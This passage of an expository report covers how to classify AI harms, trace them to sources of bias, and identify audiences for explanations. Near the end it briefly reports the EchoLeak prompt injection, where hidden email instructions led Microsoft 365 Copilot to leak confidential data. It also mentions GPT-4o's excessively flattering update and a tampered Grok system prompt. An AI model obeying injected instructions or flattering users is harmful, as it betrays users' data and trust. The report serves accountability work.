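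They illustrate the layers with misinformation. A capability test can show that a system tends to produce false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them, for what purpose, and whether the application labels them as machine-made. Any damage to public trust depends on things like the norms for sharing information and whether there are fact-checkers.

The layers help expose the common mistake of treating a test of the model as evidence about what happened to people. But Weidinger and colleagues designed them to organise safety tests, and they describe the boundaries between them as gradual. One harm can leave evidence in all three layers, so an investigator needs to determine which layers were necessary for it to happen. The layers also differ from stages of development, which Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of harm cover.

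Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6 per cent of the safety evaluations in the same review tested capability, while 9.1 per cent tested human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact. Anyone investigating a system from that period will probably find plenty of evidence about the model and little about its use.

### Who caused it, and whether anyone meant to

The largest classification for questions of cause and intent is the AI Risk Repository, a database maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built it from existing lists of AI risks. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted in two ways.

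Their causal classification has three parts. *Entity* is whether a human decision or an AI system caused the risk, with "other" for interactions between the two and for unclear cases. *Intent* is whether the outcome was expected or unexpected by whoever was pursuing a goal. *Timing* is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, again with an "other" option. Their domain classification sorts risks by subject into seven domains:

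- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains, such as "overreliance and unsafe use".

This structure is useful for sorting many cases and noticing which ones an organisation has overlooked, but less useful for explaining a single harm. Slattery and colleagues concede that choosing between human and AI as the cause is a simplification, because many risks come from both together. A company that enters "AI" as the cause of a refused loan also avoids naming whoever chose the threshold.

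Intent also needs care, because Slattery and colleagues count an outcome as intentional if it was an *expected* result of pursuing a goal. A lender that sets a threshold of 0.65 expects to turn away some people who would have repaid, so by this definition those refusals are arguably intentional, even though the lender had nothing against the applicants. In ordinary speech, people would call them unintended. An explanation should avoid the words "intentional" and "unintended" and state what the lender foresaw and what it was aiming for.

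It also helps to record whether people used the system as its developer intended, separately from whether they meant harm. For example, a hospital might, without meaning harm, try a tool on children when the developer had tested it only on adults. The causal classification would label any resulting harm "unintentional", just as it would for an error during normal use. The two cases need different explanations, because in the first somebody at the hospital decided to extend the tool's use.

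### How severe it was, and whether anyone can undo it

The MIT classifications leave out severity and likelihood. One way to add severity is to rate it by setting. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for testing language models for bias, classes bias in medicine, law, recruitment and mental health as severe because it can do irreversible damage. It rates bias in education, recommendations and translation as moderate, and bias in news summaries and general chatbots as mild. The final score gives severe, moderate and mild settings weights of 3, 2 and 1.

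Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers are subjective and note that medical translation would belong in the severe tier, so a tier is only a first guess about a particular harm. Khan and Prithula treat reversibility and duration as separate attributes, which is a better model for an individual case. A harm can be brief but permanent, as when somebody reads a private message, or last a year and still be reversible, as when a bank repays wrong charges.

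Numerical severity ratings may give a false impression of precision. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Harmonics* that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, often rate the severity of the same incident differently because they lack complete information. The paper's solution is to rank severities from lower to higher without claiming to know how far apart they are. This suits an organisation with many cases to prioritise, but in an explanation of a single case, a description such as "a night in custody and an arrest record that still exists" is more informative than a rating.

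### One false match in three settings

An invented example shows how the answers change with the setting. Face-matching software gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Maria and Joan look alike, and their photographs score 0.91 against a threshold of 0.90, so the software wrongly treats them as the same person. Real operators would probably choose different thresholds, but here the software, score and threshold stay the same throughout.

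In the first setting, Joan picks up Maria's phone at work. It unlocks, and Joan reads Maria's messages. In the second, a shop has Joan's photograph on a list of suspected shoplifters. A camera matches Maria to the photograph, and a guard orders Maria out in front of other customers. In the third, a camera has filmed Joan robbing a kiosk. The police search a million driving-licence photographs, the software returns Maria's, and an officer arrests Maria, who spends the night in a cell.

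| | Phone | Shop | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Interpersonal: loss of privacy | Interpersonal: humiliation. Allocative: loss of access to the shop | Societal, in Shelby and colleagues' scheme: wrongful arrest |
| Others who bear it | People who wrote to Maria | Other shoppers who resemble someone on the list | Maria's family, and the kiosk owner if the police stop looking for Joan |
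| Layer | Capability: the match alone opens the phone | Human interaction: the guard trusted the alert | Human interaction and systemic: the officer trusted the match, and police rules allowed the arrest |
| Use | Maria used the phone as designed, and Joan misused it | As designed | Outside the design, if the developer sold matches only as leads |
| Severity | Usually limited, but Joan cannot unread the messages | Moderate. The shop can delete the alert | Severe. The police can clear her record but cannot give back the night |
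| What to explain | How easily a similar face opens the phone, and what Maria can use instead | Why nobody compared the faces, whether the alert still exists, who else received it | How a match became an arrest, what other evidence there was, who approved it, how Maria can clear her record |

In all three settings, the score of 0.91 explains why the software matched them. It also explains much of what happened with the phone, where the match took effect without anyone's involvement. It explains very little of what happened in the police case, because officers still had to decide to make an arrest.

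Calling false matches rare also means something different in each setting. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different people. When one colleague tries Maria's phone, the software makes a single comparison, so a false match is very unlikely. If the shop has 500 photographs on its list and 2,000 visitors a day, the software makes a million comparisons and produces about ten false alerts daily. One police search of a million licence photographs also produces about ten false matches. Telling Maria that she was the victim of a rare error would be fair in the case of the phone but badly misleading in the case of the police search, because the police should have expected it to return innocent people.

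Personal circumstances can reverse the order of severity. If Maria has left a violent husband, Joan is his sister, and the messages contain Maria's new address, the case involving the phone may be the most dangerous of the three. If the software makes more false matches among women with Maria's skin colour, she has also suffered a quality-of-service harm in every setting. Shelby and colleagues consider such harms especially likely in systems that use facial features, skin tone or voice. Only a comparison between groups would reveal this harm, as with the loan refusals.

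### Whether the setting changes the verdict in practice

An invented example can only show that the classification might change. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this by having the same advice rated with and without information about its recipient.

The researchers used posts on the discussion site Reddit to produce 48 questions about health and money that anyone might ask, and put them to three language models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe) on the likelihood and severity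 of harm and the adequacy of the safeguards, first for a generic user and then for a user with a given profile.

The answers scored about 5, or "safe", without a profile and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", in both subjects and for all three models.

In a second study, the researchers tested whether users could avoid the problem by mentioning their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and those users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

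The main weakness is that Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts, and they warn against relying on the exact numbers. The judge might give any advice a lower rating when a profile mentions debt and illness, whether or not it identifies a particular danger. The second study is some evidence against this, because answers written with more knowledge of the user scored higher with the same profiles. There were also only three profiles for each level of vulnerability on each theme, and nobody acted on the advice. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is uncertain. A developer could still say truthfully that its system had passed a safety test, and a vulnerable user could also be right that the advice was unsafe for her.

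The subject of the task matters as well as the person. On the fairness tests that Mekky and colleagues ran, where 1 is best, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.81 on a set of medical questions and 0.28 on legal cases. A much smaller model, LLaMA 3B, scored 0.18 on the medical questions and 0.78 on the legal cases. A good result in one field is therefore poor evidence about another. Their claim that weighting by severity substantially changes the ranking of the models is weaker. Their unweighted totals do not match the plain averages of the twelve scores they publish for each model, and those averages give almost the same ranking as the weighted totals.

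### Whether the harm lay in the model or in its deployment

Kempermann and colleagues measured possible harm, while Jiao and colleagues studied reports of 1,331 public incidents in which AI harmed or endangered someone under 18. Most came from an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Two researchers read each report and assigned it one main failure, the one closest to the harm.

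| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment: how people and organisations designed, placed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

In one deployment failure, Snap released a chatbot in an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

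The coding is only moderately reliable. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The coders had most trouble telling breaches of social expectations from breaches of regulations, and improper use from malicious use. Both confusions fall within a single row of the table, so the totals may be more reliable than the finer categories.

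The deployment total includes 146 cases of over-reliance or misleadingly humanlike design, which a critic could instead blame on the developer's product. Counting them all as model failures would leave 633 deployment failures and 342 model failures, so deployment would still be the largest group.

The rule that each incident gets one main failure is a harder problem. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers coded this as a reliability failure, which puts it among the 196. Yet they write that the model's error was ordinary and that the severity came from the response, since nobody had to confirm the alert before armed officers arrived. An explanation that named only the model or only the deployment would leave out part of what happened to the student.

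News stories and lawsuits also describe people being handcuffed in more detail than they describe training data, so the reports may omit some faults in the models. They cover sudden, alarming events more than slow ones such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. The study is good evidence that investigators should look beyond the model, but much weaker evidence about how often the model is at fault.

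### The objection that there are too many classifications

People who classify harms don't agree on how to do it, so a sceptic might doubt that the work is worth doing. Khan and Prithula say that no systematic or agreed list of harms exists, and they propose their own, with 66 types. Slattery and colleagues sorted risks into 24 subdomains and found that the frameworks they reviewed covered only 8 of these on average. They also found the same word used for different risks. "Privacy", for example, could mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens. The AI Incident Database offers several classifications, and its description of MIT's gives 23 subdomains, although the current version has 24.

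The schemes would classify Maria's arrest very differently. Shelby and colleagues would classify it as harm to society, and Khan and Prithula as wrongful legal action against an individual. The MIT list has no entry for wrongful arrest, so a coder would have to choose between unreliable performance, over-reliance and perhaps unequal performance across groups. Weidinger and colleagues have six harm areas, including misinformation and malicious use, but the arrest doesn't clearly fit any of them. The classification is difficult partly because the lists mix causes with effects. For example, over-reliance can lead an officer to arrest the wrong person, which makes it a cause of the harm, while the arrest is the effect on her.

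Classification schemes have converged somewhat. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that uses the MIT domains to connect research on risks, records of incidents and governance documents. A shared index makes this material easier to find, but people may still classify the same case differently. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders can apply their categories consistently.

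The objection is serious for anyone who counts harms. An organisation that reports how many of its complaints involved discrimination should choose one scheme, record the version, and have two people classify a sample independently. The objection matters much less when explaining a single harm. Under any scheme, an officer arrested Maria, he relied on a match, and nobody compared the photographs. Those facts belong in the explanation, but she doesn't need to hear that she suffered a "political and civic harm".

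Used this way, a classification is a checklist, and its main danger is that it may omit some harms. Shelby and colleagues warn that their own list could divert attention from harms it does not contain, and that it reflects mainly academic and Eurocentric views. A simple precaution is to ask the person affected what the worst part was before showing her any categories. Maria might answer that her children watched the arrest, which none of these lists would have prompted anyone to record.

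## Tracing the harm to its source

Classifying Maria's arrest does not explain why the software matched her with Joan or why an officer acted on the match. The developer may have trained the software on too few photographs of women like Maria, or tested it on a collection with the same gap. The police may have treated a match as proof when the developer marketed it only as a lead. "The algorithm was biased" could describe any of these problems, so nobody can tell from it what to change.

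Suresh and Guttag sort such problems by the stage at which they enter a system. They call each source a "bias", mainly because other researchers already did, but the word does not imply that anyone was prejudiced. Their first list, in 2019, had five sources. By 2021 they had added learning bias, which covers how developers train a model, and deployment bias, which covers what people do with its output.

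### The seven sources

*Historical bias* arises when a model does harm even though its data describe the world accurately. Word embeddings, for example, turn words into lists of numbers based on how people use them in large collections of text. In those texts, "nurse" tends to occur with words for women and "engineer" with words for men, so the embeddings make the same associations. A translation tool built on the embeddings can repeat the stereotype, although nobody made a mistake in collecting the text.

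*Representation bias* arises when the data include too little of some part of the population and the model works worse for that part. (Representational harm has a similar name but is a kind of harm, and any of the seven sources can cause it.) ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million images that developers use to train image classifiers. About 45 per cent came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Classifiers trained on it were significantly worse at recognising a bridegroom, for instance, in photographs from Pakistan or India. The lender in the loan example has a similar problem, because it has repayment records only for people it chose to lend to. Even a perfectly drawn sample can include too few people from a small group. If pregnant people make up 5 per cent of adults aged 18 to 40, a model for that age group will have few examples of them.

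*Measurement bias* occurs when a proxy is too crude or is less accurate for one group than another. Tools that predict reoffending often use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. One such tool, COMPAS, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk significantly more often than white defendants. The hospital system that used past costs as a proxy for need also had measurement bias.

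A developer introduces *aggregation bias* by fitting one model to groups for whom the same data mean different things. For example, researchers who studied the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret the posts. A general-purpose language tool would have misread some emojis that had local meanings and some phrases that would have sounded aggressive elsewhere but were lyrics by a local rapper.

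*Learning bias* comes from training choices that widen differences in performance. For example, differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the model, so that the model does not reveal who was in the data. This also weakens the influence of groups with few records, so the model performs worse for them. Developers can cause the same problem by shrinking a model to save memory, because a smaller model tends to keep what is useful for the most common cases.

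*Evaluation bias* arises when the test data do not resemble the people the system will be used on. Dark-skinned women appear in only 7.4 per cent of the images in Adience and 4.4 per cent of those in IJB-A, two common tests for facial analysis. A system that misclassified every one of those women could still score 95.6 per cent on IJB-A. Commercial systems did perform far worse on dark-skinned women, and the tests had not revealed it.

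*Deployment bias* is a mismatch between the problem a model was built to solve and the way people use it. Developers designed some tools to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, but some courts have used them to help decide how long sentences should be. A study of their use in Kentucky found that testing the tools in isolation had created unrealistic expectations of their benefits.

### Where each source enters the pipeline

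Suresh and Guttag also write the whole process as a series of functions, each of which turns one thing into another. In the loan example:

- **s** (sampling) picks the people whose records go into the data, here past customers.
- **r** turns what is true of those people, X, into recorded features, X′, such as the income on file.
- **t** turns the outcome of interest, Y, into a label, Y′. Creditworthiness becomes repayment.
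- **f** is the model, which training fits to predict Y′ from X′.
- **k** computes how well f performs on test data.
- **h** turns the model's output into a decision, d, together with any other information, z, that the decision-maker has.

For a new applicant with recorded features x′, the decision is d = h(f(x′), z). In the applicant's case, f gave 0.58, and h was the 0.65 threshold and an officer who followed the recommendation.

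The lender wants a function from people's real circumstances, X, to their real creditworthiness, Y, but it gets a function from recorded circumstances, X′, to recorded labels, Y′. Training can bring the model's output closer to those labels, but it can't make the labels a more accurate measure of creditworthiness.

A remedy usually changes only one of these functions. Collecting more data changes s, for instance, but every new record still passes through r and t. If the fault is in t, the new labels will have it too. Suresh and Guttag give no table of remedies because they do not want to suggest that a general set of solutions exists. The entries below are therefore only starting points, and the remedies listed as failing for the last three sources are inferences from the formalism.

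| Source | Where it enters | A remedy that may work | A remedy that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | X and Y, the world itself | Deliberately over- or under-sample, so that the data depart from the world | Collect more data in the same way |
| Representation | The choice of population, or s | Add people the data left out | Choose new labels or a new training objective |
| Measurement | r and t | Choose better features or labels, or improve how people assign them | Collect more data with the same labels |
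| Aggregation | f, as one rule for everybody | Let the model treat groups differently | Make predictions independent of group membership |
| Learning | The way training fits f | Change the training objective, or shrink the model less | Improve the test data but keep the model |
| Evaluation | k and the test data | Report results by group, on more suitable test data | Retrain to score higher on the same test |
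| Deployment | h | Show users how uncertain a prediction is and how to use it | Make the model more accurate at its original task |

### The heart-attack detector and the hiring model

A medical researcher with a heart-attack detector and her co-worker with a hiring model both collected more records of women, which changed s, the sampling step. The fault in the detector was in s, but the hiring model had learned from raters' judgements of résumés, so its fault was in t, the step that produces the labels.

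An invented example shows why he made no progress. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women who apply are qualified. The raters approve 90 per cent of the qualified men, 60 per cent of the qualified women and nobody who is unqualified. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 500 of each are qualified, but 450 men and only 300 women get a favourable label. The share with a favourable label is therefore 45 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women, although 50 per cent of each group is qualified.

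If he adds another 10,000 women, the raters will approve about 3,000 of them, which is still 30 per cent. The extra data only makes his estimate of how often the raters approve women more precise. A sample of 100 women would usually put that rate within about nine percentage points of 30, and a sample of 10,000 within about one.

Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem either, because the same raters labelled the test records. A model that reproduced their approvals perfectly would score 100 per cent while rejecting 200 of every 500 qualified women and 50 of every 500 qualified men.

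The harm from the faulty labels depends on the rest of the pipeline. Suppose the model can infer from a résumé whether an applicant is qualified and what sex they are. It will then estimate the chance of approval at 0.9 for a qualified man and 0.6 for a qualified woman. If the company interviews everyone above 0.5, all the qualified applicants get interviews and the faulty labels make no difference. If it sets the threshold at 0.7, the combination of the faulty labels and the higher threshold prevents any woman from getting an interview.

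It also needs the model to tell men from women. If nothing in the résumés indicated sex, and equal numbers of men and women applied, every qualified person would get 0.75. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a similar experiment on medical images. For each combination of image collection and patient characteristic, the researchers trained ten models on data that under-diagnosed one group of patients and ten on the original, correct labels, then tested them all on correct labels. The false labels caused no statistically significant loss of performance when the groups were harder to distinguish in the images (below 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). As the groups became easier to distinguish beyond that point, the models trained on false labels performed increasingly worse on the under-diagnosed group. The false labels were a small share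 of the total, so a company whose raters make many more mistakes should not count on the same protection.

The medical researcher was lucky. Doctors might have failed to diagnose women's heart attacks, leaving them out of the labels, which would have been measurement bias. Or women's symptoms might have differed from men's in a way that one simple rule could not capture, which would have been aggregation bias. In either case, as in the actual one, she would at first have seen the same result, a detector that missed too many women.

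### Telling the sources apart

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) lists these same three possibilities (different signs, different labelling and too few records) and acknowledges that outside artificial experiments people often don't know which one applies. It recommends studying a model's errors before trying to correct them.

The type of system is only a first clue to the source of a harm. According to Suresh and Guttag, image recognition often suffers from representation or evaluation bias, because developers gather many image collections from the web. Labels that record human decisions, such as diagnoses or ratings, suggest measurement bias. Medical systems often risk aggregation bias, and systems that advise people risk deployment bias.

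A common next step is to train the model on a quarter, a half and all of a group's records and see whether its error rate for the group keeps falling. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain why this sometimes works. They split the difference in error between two groups into three parts:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

N is noise, the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. B is bias in the statistical sense, the systematic error of a given type of model. V is variance, the error that arises because predictions depend on which records happened to be in the training data. The subscripts stand for the two groups.

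Suppose, again with invented figures, that the heart-attack detector's error rate is 20 per cent for women and 8 per cent for men. If 9 of the 12 points come from variance, more records of women could remove most of the gap. If they come from noise instead, more records will not help much, and the hospital has to measure something else, perhaps with a blood test. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap on average unless it gets additional information or predicts less accurately than it could.

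All of this assumes the labels are correct. In the hiring example, the calculation would compare the model with the raters' opinions, so it could show no gap while the company rejected qualified women. It makes sense to check the labels first. The company could ask new raters to assess a few hundred résumés without names or other signs of sex, or give a sample of applicants a practical test. A hospital could have specialists re-examine a sample of cases that the original doctors dismissed.

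If extra records don't help, that doesn't prove the labels are wrong. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) cites several studies in which increasing a group's share of the training data did little or nothing for its results. The source of the records can also matter. In the intensive-care study *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), the researchers got the best results from data that corrected a mismatch between the model's average prediction for a group and that group's actual outcomes. For most groups, well-chosen extra data did better than badly chosen data followed by calibration, which adjusts a model's scores to match observed rates. Combining well-chosen data with calibration generally worked best. An investigator can therefore conclude little from a single batch of new records that brings no improvement.

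The source of the harm also determines what the explanation must include. Someone who was turned down because of measurement bias should be told what the label actually recorded; the number of women in the training data would be irrelevant.

| Source | How to check for it | What the explanation has to mention |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | See whether the harm remains when sampling and measurement are sound, and study the history of the field | The past inequality in the data, and who decided to build on it |
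| Representation | Compare the people in the data with the people the system assesses | Who was missing, and how much worse the system works for them |
| Measurement | Measure a sample in another way and compare the errors by group | What the label recorded, and whose judgement or conduct it reflected |
| Aggregation | Fit a model to each group and see whether the same feature predicts different things | That one rule covered people for whom the same fact means different things |
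| Learning | Retrain on the same data with another objective or a larger model | What the developer was trying to improve, and who lost by it |
| Evaluation | Recalculate the results by group and by type of error | Whom the developer tested the system on, and what the advertised accuracy conceals |
| Deployment | Compare the intended use with records of decisions and overrides | What the system was for, and what staff did with its output |

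The choice of error rate matters when checking for evaluation bias. Suresh and Guttag point out that police may care most about how often a predictive system misses high-risk people, while the communities they police may care most about how often it flags innocent people. A report that gives only one of these rates can reassure one audience while leaving out what the other needs to know.

### Whether the source predicts the kind of harm

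An investigator who has found the source might hope to predict the kinds of harm it will cause. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) developed a method for making such predictions before anyone builds a system. It uses five sources: representation, measurement, algorithmic, evaluation and deployment bias. These overlap with Suresh and Guttag's seven, but historical bias comes under representation bias, algorithmic bias roughly corresponds to learning bias, and aggregation bias has no separate entry.

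The researchers applied the method to disease diagnosis and hiring. For each source, they used ChatGPT to draft a short story about a biased system from the point of view of a patient or applicant, a developer, or the institution. After a one-hour lecture on the subject, 251 students at two European universities each read two stories and chose up to two harms the person or institution might suffer, using a list based on Shelby and colleagues' classification. For the stories about patients and applicants, the students also chose harms to the social groups those people belonged to. ChatGPT answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. They arranged the results in a grid, with the affected parties in the rows, the sources in the columns and the most frequently chosen harms in the cells.

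For patients, damage to health and well-being was the most common answer, or tied for most common, under all five sources, with 47 to 80 per cent of answers. For job applicants, the answers clustered around lost opportunities. The setting seems to have influenced the main harm more than the source did. If so, an investigator can't infer the source from the harm. A missed diagnosis looks much the same to the patient whether the fault was in the sampling, the labels or the testing.

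The sources differed most clearly in harm to groups of patients. In the story about measurement bias, 79 per cent of the answers included stereotyping and 63 per cent included denying people the chance to define their own identity. In the story about evaluation bias, alienation was the most common answer, at 44 per cent.

Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the answers differed by source for eight combinations of field and affected party. They used a lenient threshold, p < 0.10, at which chance alone would produce about one positive result in eight tests. They got five, so some of the differences are probably real. Only the result for groups of patients (p = 0.001) would remain significant after the usual correction for eight tests. Each story also received only about 16 responses, so the researchers could easily have missed real differences.

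Each source had only one story per field, so the answers may reflect the plot rather than the source. In the diagnosis story about algorithmic bias, for example, the model treated age as a fixed sign of a risky pregnancy, and a relatively high share of answers said that it treated a social category as fixed. Some students also chose technology-facilitated violence for stories that contained no violence. Tantalaki and colleagues describe the links as perceptions and do not claim that they are causal. After a harm, the grid works best as a list of prompts. If the source was measurement bias, it is worth asking the people affected whether they felt stereotyped as well as whether they lost money or treatment.

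### Harms with several sources, or none on the list

Suresh and Guttag say that their categories are not mutually exclusive, and their examples show this. They use reoffending tools to illustrate both measurement and deployment bias, and the arrest figures also reflect the history of policing. They also moved historical bias from r and t, where they had placed it alongside measurement bias in 2019, to X and Y in 2021.

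In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask whether any classification of incidents can avoid both overlaps and gaps without becoming too coarse to be useful, and they treat the question as unsolved. They mostly accept having several classifications, since these can answer different questions about one incident. An explanation can also draw on several, as long as it doesn't force a choice between them. In the hiring example, the company could have prevented the harm by correcting the labels or by lowering the threshold to 0.5. A rejected woman should be told about both the labels and the threshold, because different people were responsible for them.

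Sometimes a harm results from several changes acting together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the company's view that several changes to training "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who examined each change separately might have found no fault with any of them. *LAAF* (2026), a survey of accountability for language models, argues that harms accumulate across a system's life and that a problem nobody deals with at one stage tends to resurface at the next.

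Other harms don't fit any category on the list. Even if the lender's data, model and tests were all sound and the officer used the score as intended, the lender's threshold would still turn away some people who would have repaid. The threshold belongs to h, but "deployment bias" would be the wrong name for the harm because the officer used the score as intended. The refused applicant needs to know that the lender made a deliberate trade-off, and searching for a bias could distract from that.

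Malicious use is missing too. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined real incidents involving systems that produce text, images or other content, and found that malicious use was a common cause. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system. One could stretch deployment bias to cover a fraudster who clones somebody's voice, but the explanation given to the victim would then focus on the mismatch between the system's intended and actual use, when the main fact is that a person set out to deceive her.

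### Language models and agents

Much of the framework still applies to language models. Developers often train these models further on people's ratings of the models' answers, and these ratings are labels in the sense of t. If people rate answers that agree with them above answers that are correct, their approval is a poor proxy for quality, and the result is measurement bias. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) says that generative models share risk factors with older systems but can worsen existing harms and create new ones.

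Some of the new causes have no counterpart among the seven. Developers usually give a language model a *system prompt*, standing instructions that precede whatever the user types. In May 2025 someone modified the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and the chatbot began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An explanation based on the training data would have missed this cause.

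Suresh and Guttag's pipeline fits *agents*, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or an email account, even less well. In the pipeline, a model makes a prediction and then a person or institution acts on it through h, but an agent may act on its own output, look at the result and act again many times before anyone checks.

Ezell and colleagues propose a different set of causes for agents, based on methods that accident investigators use in fields such as aviation. *System factors* are the same wherever the agent runs. They are the training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt, and the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to one occasion, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool, or a web page with false information. *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable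 action, or carry the action out. The term describes the agent's observable behavior, and Ezell and colleagues stress that it implies nothing about a humanlike mind. System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which then lead to the harm.

The scheme has been applied to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it. The public record shows that the email supplied the instructions and Copilot's filters missed them. It doesn't show whether the model mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two errors might need different corrections.

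The categories overlap here as well. An agent's reward function, which scores its behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the task. Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever category best helps to find a remedy. The more practical part of their proposal is a list of the records that an investigator needs to tell the causes apart:

- Activity logs contain the user's request, any outside text the agent read, and what it did. They can reveal hidden instructions in an email or a web page.
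- Change logs and other system documents show whether a recent update to the model or the surrounding code could be responsible.
- Records about tools show what the agent had permission to do, and whether a tool failed.

Agents may also record the reasoning they write out before acting. This reasoning can contain a false assumption or an openly stated bad plan, but it does not always match the process that produced the action, so it needs support from other evidence.

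Public databases rarely contain any of these records, and their labels can be too broad to explain much. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. In one, the vehicle braked unexpectedly, and in the other, it misidentified a stop sign. A general classification could list both under the same harm and technical cause, so the people injured would get the same explanation for different failures.

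The records may also disappear before anyone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept the inputs and outputs of its models for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed with some approved customers to store nothing by default. If someone complains six weeks after an agent emptied their account, nobody may be able to tell whether a hidden instruction, a faulty tool or the model caused the loss. The explanation should then list the causes that remain possible and the missing record that would have identified the right one.

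## Identifying the audiences and what each wants to do

After tracing a harm, or at least narrowing down its causes, an investigator must decide who should hear about it. A hospital might prepare separate explanations for the patient and the regulator but forget the daughter who manages the patient's appointments or the nurse who will have to answer her questions. Some researchers group audiences by role and others by expertise. A more recent approach separates what people know from what they want to do.

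### Lists of roles

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, define six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system:

- *Creators* own the system or build it.
- *Operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- *Executors* make decisions using those outputs.
- *Decision subjects* are the people those decisions affect.
- *Data subjects* are the people whose personal data went into training the system.
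- *Examiners* audit or investigate it.

One person can have several roles. A driver who plans a route with a phone app is the app's operator, executor and decision subject at once.

The list can separate people a complaints procedure might group together. In Tomsett and colleagues' loan scenario, the employee who meets the applicant is only an operator. This employee probably can't tell the applicant why the threshold is 0.65. The executors are the senior staff who decided how a score becomes an approval or a refusal. The data subjects are earlier applicants, who may not know that anyone used their records.

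Each role has typical aims, and these can conflict. The applicant may want to know how to get a better score, while the lender worries that she'll use the explanation to game the system. An examiner needs the explanation exactly as it stood when the lender made the decision, which can be hard to preserve if the model keeps changing. A data subject may want to know whether deleting her record would have any effect. Deletion takes effect at once in a system that compares each new case with stored ones, but it doesn't change a neural network until someone retrains it.

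It is not always clear who has which role. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when a system recommends treatments. The doctor chooses what to recommend and would have to answer to a professional body for it, but the patient decides whether to go ahead. Either could be the executor, and so could a parent if the patient is a child.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, drew up a shorter list after interviewing 22 practitioners from 20 companies. *Builders* design and test a model. *Breakers* check it against their knowledge of the subject, the business or the law. *Consumers* use its output. In the loan example, the consumer is the bank's representative, who handles the request and has to justify the refusal, and the refused applicant has no category of her own. Most of the interviewees were data scientists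 or machine learning engineers, and many said the users of their models worked for the same company. The list describes how companies organise this work, but an investigator who relied on it could leave out the person harmed.

Newer lists of audiences include the people affected by a system. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses five groups: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) uses developers, validators, operators and subjects. It also warns that grouping people by job title can separate those who want the same thing, such as developers and data scientists who both want to understand a model better.

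### From novice to expert

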